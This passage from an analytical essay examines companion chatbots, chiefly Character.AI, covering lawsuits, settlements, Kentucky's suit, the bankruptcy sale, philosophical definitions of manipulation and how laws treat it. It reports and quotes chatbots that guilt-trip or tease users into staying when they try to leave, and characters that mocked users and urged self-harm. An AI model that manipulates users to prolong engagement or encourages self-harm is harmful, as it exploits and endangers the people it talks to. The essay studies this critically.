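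Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims entirely, without allowing her to rewrite it. That claim was for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct that is deliberate or reckless. Conway also dismissed Alphabet from the case, though not permanently, but kept Google in it despite Google's argument that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

The claim under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act was more important to the question of manipulation, and the court allowed it to proceed. It did not require Garcia to show that anyone had intended to cause distress. A trial on it might have led to a ruling on whether a company may sell a chatbot that presents itself as a person in love.

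### The settlements and the limits on minors

That trial never took place. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, and on 15 October Garcia permanently withdrew the case. The docket does not include the settlement terms.

Moen lists three other family suits that ended the same way that month. Two parents sued in Texas in December 2024 on behalf of their children, and the docket contains no ruling on the merits. In Colorado, the parents of a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide sued in September 2025. They alleged that a character told her how much it loved her and that she withdrew from her family and friends. In the third suit, from New York, the plaintiff described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", which a California probate court approved in July 2026.

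The settlements may well have been the best outcome for the families. They also mean that nobody has had to testify at trial about whether Character.AI knew how its characters kept users on the app, or whether it measured the effect.

Character.AI began changing its rules on the day Garcia sued. Kentucky's lawyers list the changes in their complaint and object to all of them.

| Date | What the company changed | Kentucky's objection |
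|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A pop-up pointing to a suicide prevention line, less suggestive content for minors, a notice after an hour's use | Below industry standards and insufficient |
| December 2024 | Minors see only characters that staff have reviewed and cannot create public ones | Users went on reporting harmful chats in 2025 |
| March 2025 | Parents can see how long a teenager spends on the app and with which characters | Parents cannot see the chats, and a child can avoid the reports by changing an email address |
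| October–November 2025 | Time limits for minors, then no open-ended chat | A false birth date gets around the ban, and minors can still watch romantic and violent "Stories" between characters |

Two of these measures, the hourly notice and the time limits, directly address how long people stay. None of the measures restricts what a character may say to someone who is trying to leave, though the Harvard audit found a problem in about a quarter of Character.AI's replies to such users. The ban on open-ended chat removes the pressure to stay for the minors it actually keeps out, but adults get the same characters as before.

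### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the parties in the Garcia case announced their settlement. It was the first lawsuit by a state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). According to WKMS (2026), Coleman said that children had "fallen prey to this manipulative technology" and that thousands of Kentuckians under 18 were using it.

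Coleman's complaint comes close to treating emotional design as an offence in itself. He alleges that Character.AI's design makes users believe a chatbot is a real person and draws out emotional responses "in order to manipulate user behavior". As evidence, he cites Apple App Store reviews taken from Garcia's complaint and an assessment by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families. Its reviewers concluded that the characters are designed to create emotional bonds. They also warned that characters can contradict the app's disclaimers by insisting they are real.

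The main legal claim rests on Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, which forbids deceptive and unfair practices. The deception claim is mostly about safety. Coleman alleges that the company called the app safe for minors and did not disclose that its chatbots would, among many other things, manipulate users psychologically and encourage isolation. Kentucky could win on deception without a ruling that manipulation is unlawful, because hiding any serious risk from customers can be deceptive. A court would more likely judge the design itself under the ban on unfair practices, which Coleman also invokes. He wants a court order to make the app safe, as well as penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation.

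There is little public evidence in the case of what the company intended. Coleman alleges that Character.AI tracks usage by age group and creates new characters to follow demand and market trends, so that people come back and stay. The January version of the complaint had long blacked-out passages, some apparently about usage. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. Reuters's report on it, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), describes chatbots that insulted a user's appearance and encouraged self-harm, but gives no internal engagement targets or staff messages about keeping users in the chat.

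Those conversations are alarming, but they are poor evidence of an engagement tactic, since abusing users is not an obvious way to keep them. Horwitz also notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. One example bears on what the company knew. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, a user told its help centre in March 2025 that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to end their life, and the help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

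Coleman also quotes interviews from 2023 in which Shazeer said that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can" and that the most fun part was putting something out and letting people use it however they liked. He expected the app to be very helpful to lonely or depressed people. These remarks suggest that he was in a hurry and knew vulnerable people would use the app, but not that he planned to exploit them.

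Even the basic usage figures are hard to reconcile. Coleman cites press reports of more than 2 billion minutes of chat a month and more than 20 million monthly users, which comes to roughly 100 minutes per user per month. Adams later gave the bankruptcy court an average of about 120 minutes a *day*. The user base had shrunk by then, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Adams's average may cover only the people who open the app on a given day, or only heavy users.

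Character.AI has said that it puts its users' safety first, and Google maintains that it had no part in developing the company's products.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, one day after a referee approved the individual family settlements. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but a state can usually keep enforcing its consumer protection laws, so the filing does not by itself end Kentucky's case.

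Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. Several of their states had begun investigating the company after Garcia sued, and that investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The attorneys general were concerned that a buyer could drop the limits on minors, because the company had adopted them voluntarily. In November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale of users' chats, TechSpot reported.

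The company announced the sale of the platform in early December, but the court still has to approve it. Under the announced terms, the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, and the buyer receives other users' data.

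## Manipulation or product design

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether a clinging goodbye counts depends partly on the definition. Three replies from the Harvard experiments show where philosophers differ. When a user says they are leaving, the chatbot can answer "Goodbye and take care", or "before you go, I want to say one more thing" (the FOMO hook), or "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" (the guilt-inducing line).

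### What counts as manipulation

Writers on technology usually call influence manipulative if it is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. AI researchers still use versions of this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective they cannot see.

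By this test, the neutral goodbye is harmless. Surprisingly, the guilt-inducing line is too, because the begging is not covert. The hook is harder to classify, because users can see that it is meant to keep them chatting but may not notice that they are staying out of curiosity.

*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), raises an objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. People often call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulation, even though they are hard to miss. Some philosophers answer that only the purpose of the influence has to be hidden. A character says that it needs the user, while the company needs the user's time or money. By that definition, the guilt-inducing line is manipulation, at least for users who haven't thought about how the app makes money.

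Other definitions depend on how the influence affects a person's reasoning. If manipulation has to bypass reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, none of the three replies comes close to qualifying. A more useful definition treats manipulation as trickery, which means getting someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or more guilt than the situation deserves. The guilt-inducing line fits this definition well, since there is no good evidence that the Harvard chatbot suffered when people logged off. But the trick may have mostly failed, because guilt explained none of the line's effect in the experiment.

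The hook implies that the chatbot already has something to tell the user, but a language model writes its next message only after the user replies. The hook is a small deception if that message turns out to be filler, but not if it is worth reading.

The survey also describes manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, in which the manipulator makes refusing unpleasant. The guilt-inducing line does this openly, and the hook does it slightly, because leaving in the middle of someone's sentence feels rude. Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work through mistakes. Under pressure, the mistake is acting against one's own better judgement. That may describe the participants who said goodbye a second time, but some of them may have thought it was worth taking ten seconds to answer politely.

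Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, take a different approach and break the problem into four parts.

- An *incentive* exists if a behaviour raises the reward an AI system receives in training.
- A system has *intent* if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This is meant to separate accidents from systematic patterns, and implies nothing about consciousness.
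- *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*, on one proposal they discuss, means that the person would have been better off overall without the action.

They do not combine these into a definition, because each part has problems. An incentive can exist without the system acting on it. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in a language model, and deciding which influences are harmful is partly a value judgement.

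| Question | Neutral goodbye | FOMO hook | Guilt-inducing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | No | Partly | No, though its purpose may be |
| Does it mislead? | No | Only if nothing worth hearing follows | Yes |
| Does it apply pressure? | No | Slightly | Yes |
| Would training on engagement favour it? | No | Yes | Yes, but less |
| What did it cost the average participant? | Nothing | About 82 seconds | About 26 seconds |

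The tests give the most conflicting results for the guilt-inducing line, which most people would probably pick as the worst of the three. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, someone who notices the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But "coerced" is too strong for a user who sees through the begging, resents it and types another message anyway. The paper cites a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and Harvard's participants had an "End Conversation" button. Open emotional pressure seems to need its own category, or a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on secrecy.

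### When nobody intended the effect

A guilt-inducing line may come from an employee's instructions, a reward model's selection or the language model's imitation of fiction. Only the employee would have meant to prolong the chat. Carroll and colleagues quote another version of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition that requires intentional influence. Under that version, lines from the other two sources are not manipulation, whatever their effect. Carroll and colleagues' own looser notion of intent might cover the reward model, which systematically selects replies for their effect. Imitation looks more like an accident, although it is hard to dismiss as chance when it produces such lines in a large share of conversations.

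The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses almost exactly this problem, using the example of an algorithm that tests versions of an interface and keeps whichever ones retain users. Some philosophers would drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, while others would call such influence "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method gives people good reasons to comply. On a related view, the carelessness is the designers', and a company would be responsible for a manipulative chatbot if it hadn't taken enough care to prevent one.

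Carelessness is the most useful of these standards for companion apps because outsiders can judge it without knowing a company's motives. What counts as careless also changes over time. In 2023 a company could plausibly have been unaware that its characters begged people to stay. The Harvard audit named five apps in August 2025, and a company on that list has much less excuse if it has not checked how its characters respond when users say goodbye.

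### The case for calling it product design

Companies can fairly say that users asked for this. Character.AI describes itself as a place to "write your own stories" and role-play with characters, and someone who picks a possessive vampire presumably wants him to be possessive. Much of what people do on the app is clearly fiction. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of the sessions in chat histories provided by 237 users contained romantic or intimate role-play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that playing on an audience's emotions in drama, or using trickery in games, may not be wrong at all. It also cites the philosopher Sarah Buss, who argues that courtship involves a good deal of manipulation, much of it benign.

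This defence is strong for the vampire but weaker when a user steps out of the story. "I think I'll log off now", one of the goodbyes in the Harvard audit, is a remark about the app, and a reply that ignores this uses the fiction to keep a customer. In practice, remarks about the app can be hard to tell from lines in the story, since "I have to go" could be either. The defence is also weaker for Replika, whose slogan is "The AI companion who cares", because people who sign up for a caring friend haven't obviously agreed to guilt trips. Patricia Greenspan's view, which the survey also reports, explains the difference. She holds that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of the relationship, and that those terms vary.

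Another defence is that the FOMO hook is only a cliffhanger, like those that hold attention in novels, television series and games. De Freitas and colleagues would reply that the hook kept people in the chat without making them expect more enjoyment. That is a good answer to the claim that people stayed for fun, but people also finish mediocre detective novels to find out who did it, and few of them feel wronged. A better objection is that a writer who ends on a cliffhanger has normally planned another chapter, while the chatbot may have nothing to tell. The hook also arrives just after the user has announced a decision to stop, though it is still the tactic closest to ordinary entertainment.

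Defenders can also say that a warm companion who shows no regret at parting would be a worse product. That is probably true, but a companion can show regret without pressuring the user to stay, for example by saying "I enjoyed this, see you tomorrow." The guilt-inducing line doesn't seem to make a better product either, since it put off many readers in the third Harvard experiment.

### The free-speech defence

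The companies argue that a chatbot's words are legally protected speech, however manipulative. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025) sets out the case that Character Technologies made against Megan Garcia's suit. The company argued that courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product liability claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech said to have led a minor to suicide. It also argued that users have a right to receive speech, so a court can protect the conversation without deciding whether the chatbot or its maker is the speaker. The company warned that a win for Garcia would chill the whole industry, and that the changes she wanted would make the characters less engaging and less lifelike.

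FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, sided with the company on the constitutional question. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. After the judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, FIRE asked her to allow an immediate appeal, arguing that the issue was too important to leave for years.

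FIRE has a point about broad rules. A law against "emotionally manipulative" chatbot replies would leave officials to decide which emotions a fictional character may express, and would cover a lot of good fiction. But FIRE's argument is about what the state may punish, and a reply can be legally protected and still be manipulative. The argument is also weak when applied to goodbyes, since a user's right to receive speech is an odd reason to protect messages sent after that user has asked to stop. A narrow rule would be easier to defend because it would regulate how the product works without restricting the emotions characters may express. It could, for instance, require an app to end the session on request or bar companies from selecting replies by how long they delay an exit.

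### Whether companions help or harm

The evidence on whether companion apps help lonely people is mixed, and none of it isolates the effect of clingy replies when users say goodbye. If the apps made lonely people much better off, that benefit might outweigh the harm of a few such replies.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026). Those who named companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48, 95% CI −0.70 to −0.25). The association was stronger among people who used the app intensively or confided in it a lot. Heavier use overall went with *higher* well-being, so time spent on the app is not in itself a sign of harm. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from the app. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it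 cannot separate cause from effect.

Stanford (2026) nonetheless quotes one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". That describes a change in feelings, which this survey didn't measure.

The team's follow-up, *Living with AI Companions*, did track people over time. How much people used the app at the start did not directly predict their later well-being, and the indirect links, through continued use and less time with others, were tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 on a standardised scale. Well over half of the original participants dropped out. A separate 12-month study in four English-speaking countries, described in Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, suggests a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and may then become lonelier.

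Experiments can give better evidence about causes. Earlier research by De Freitas's team found that companions relieved loneliness, which the team attributes to people feeling heard. *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes a trial led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, in which nearly 300 first-term students spent two weeks either texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting daily with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Those who texted another student became less lonely than the journal group, while those who used the companion did no better or worse than the journal group.

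In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse by having ChatGPT users give up AI assistants. Among 625 participants, those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and they spent more time with other people. Most participants used ChatGPT for work, so the result may not apply to people who use a companion because they have few others to talk to.

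This evidence as a whole is too weak to show that companion apps harm the average adult or to justify selling them as a cure for loneliness. It matters less to the argument about goodbyes than it first seems, because an app could keep whatever comfort it provides without begging users to stay.

### How the law treats a guilt-inducing goodbye

Philosophers can call a reply manipulative without showing that it did any damage. Most laws require more than that.

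Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

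The guilt-inducing line could be "purposefully manipulative", though it isn't subliminal. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses the draft law, reads "purposefully" as excluding chance behaviour but not systematic patterns, and says that a system can have intent in this sense without reasoning as a human does. On that reading, a company might violate the ban even if no employee wanted the chatbot to beg. The requirement of significant harm is a greater obstacle. Keeping an adult in the app for another half a minute doesn't meet it, so a regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as repeated appeals that had helped to isolate a vulnerable user. The Act also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but that ban has a similar harm threshold. De Freitas and colleagues write that the farewell tactics "align with" the Act's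 language on manipulation, which is true only if one ignores the harm requirement.

In the United States, the FTC treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A chatbot's "I need you" is false on any ordinary reading, but a company would argue that reasonable adults know the chatbot's feelings are pretend. This defense is weaker if the users are children or the company's own advertising says the companion cares. The FTC, like most federal and state law on deceptive practices, does not require proof of intent, though Carroll and colleagues note that courts still treat intent as important evidence.

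A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the benefits don't outweigh the injury. Small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury, which helps a case against an app with millions of users. But since 1980 the FTC's policy has been that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. An adult can also avoid the begging by closing the app. A case about money, such as one over an upgrade offer made at an emotional moment, would be easier to bring than a case about guilt.

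California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, specifically regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. The law doesn't prohibit a companion from telling an adult who is trying to leave the chat that it exists solely for them. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage more use, but legislators removed that provision.

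Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, lists "manipulative engagement techniques" to be kept away from minors. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation. That closely describes the guilt-inducing line, and the bill requires no proof of harm in the individual case. The hook would be harder to cover because it simulates none of those feelings.

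China's internet regulator took another approach in its draft rules on humanlike AI, published for comment in December 2025. The rules would require emotional companionship services to offer an easy way out and forbid them to obstruct users who want to leave. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button or using certain words, the service would have to stop promptly. Officials could enforce this without defining manipulation or judging what anyone felt. A guilt-inducing line or a hook would be a violation if it followed a clear request to leave, whether the user was an adult or a child.

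### Why disclosure does little

Most chatbot bills in US states rely on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Karpas that this approach is based on a misunderstanding of the problem. In her research, nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, and knowing it doesn't change how they respond. Owners of Tamagotchis, the electronic pets of the 1990s, also knew their pets were toys and looked after them anyway.

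An experiment on another kind of chatbot supports her and suggests what might work better. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns such as flattery and favouring certain brands. Participants could flag anything they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. Teaching them about the tactics beforehand did not significantly change their behaviour. A brief warning when a tactic appeared cut the rate at which they followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, although the people who were warned were no better at spotting the tactics. When the warning also required a written response, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

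Choosing a hotel is quite different from leaving a companion, so the size of the effect may differ, but timing probably matters in both cases. A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is artificial will miss most goodbyes, and users already know this. A note beside the guilt-inducing line, saying that the app often answers goodbyes this way, would reach users while they were deciding whether to reply.
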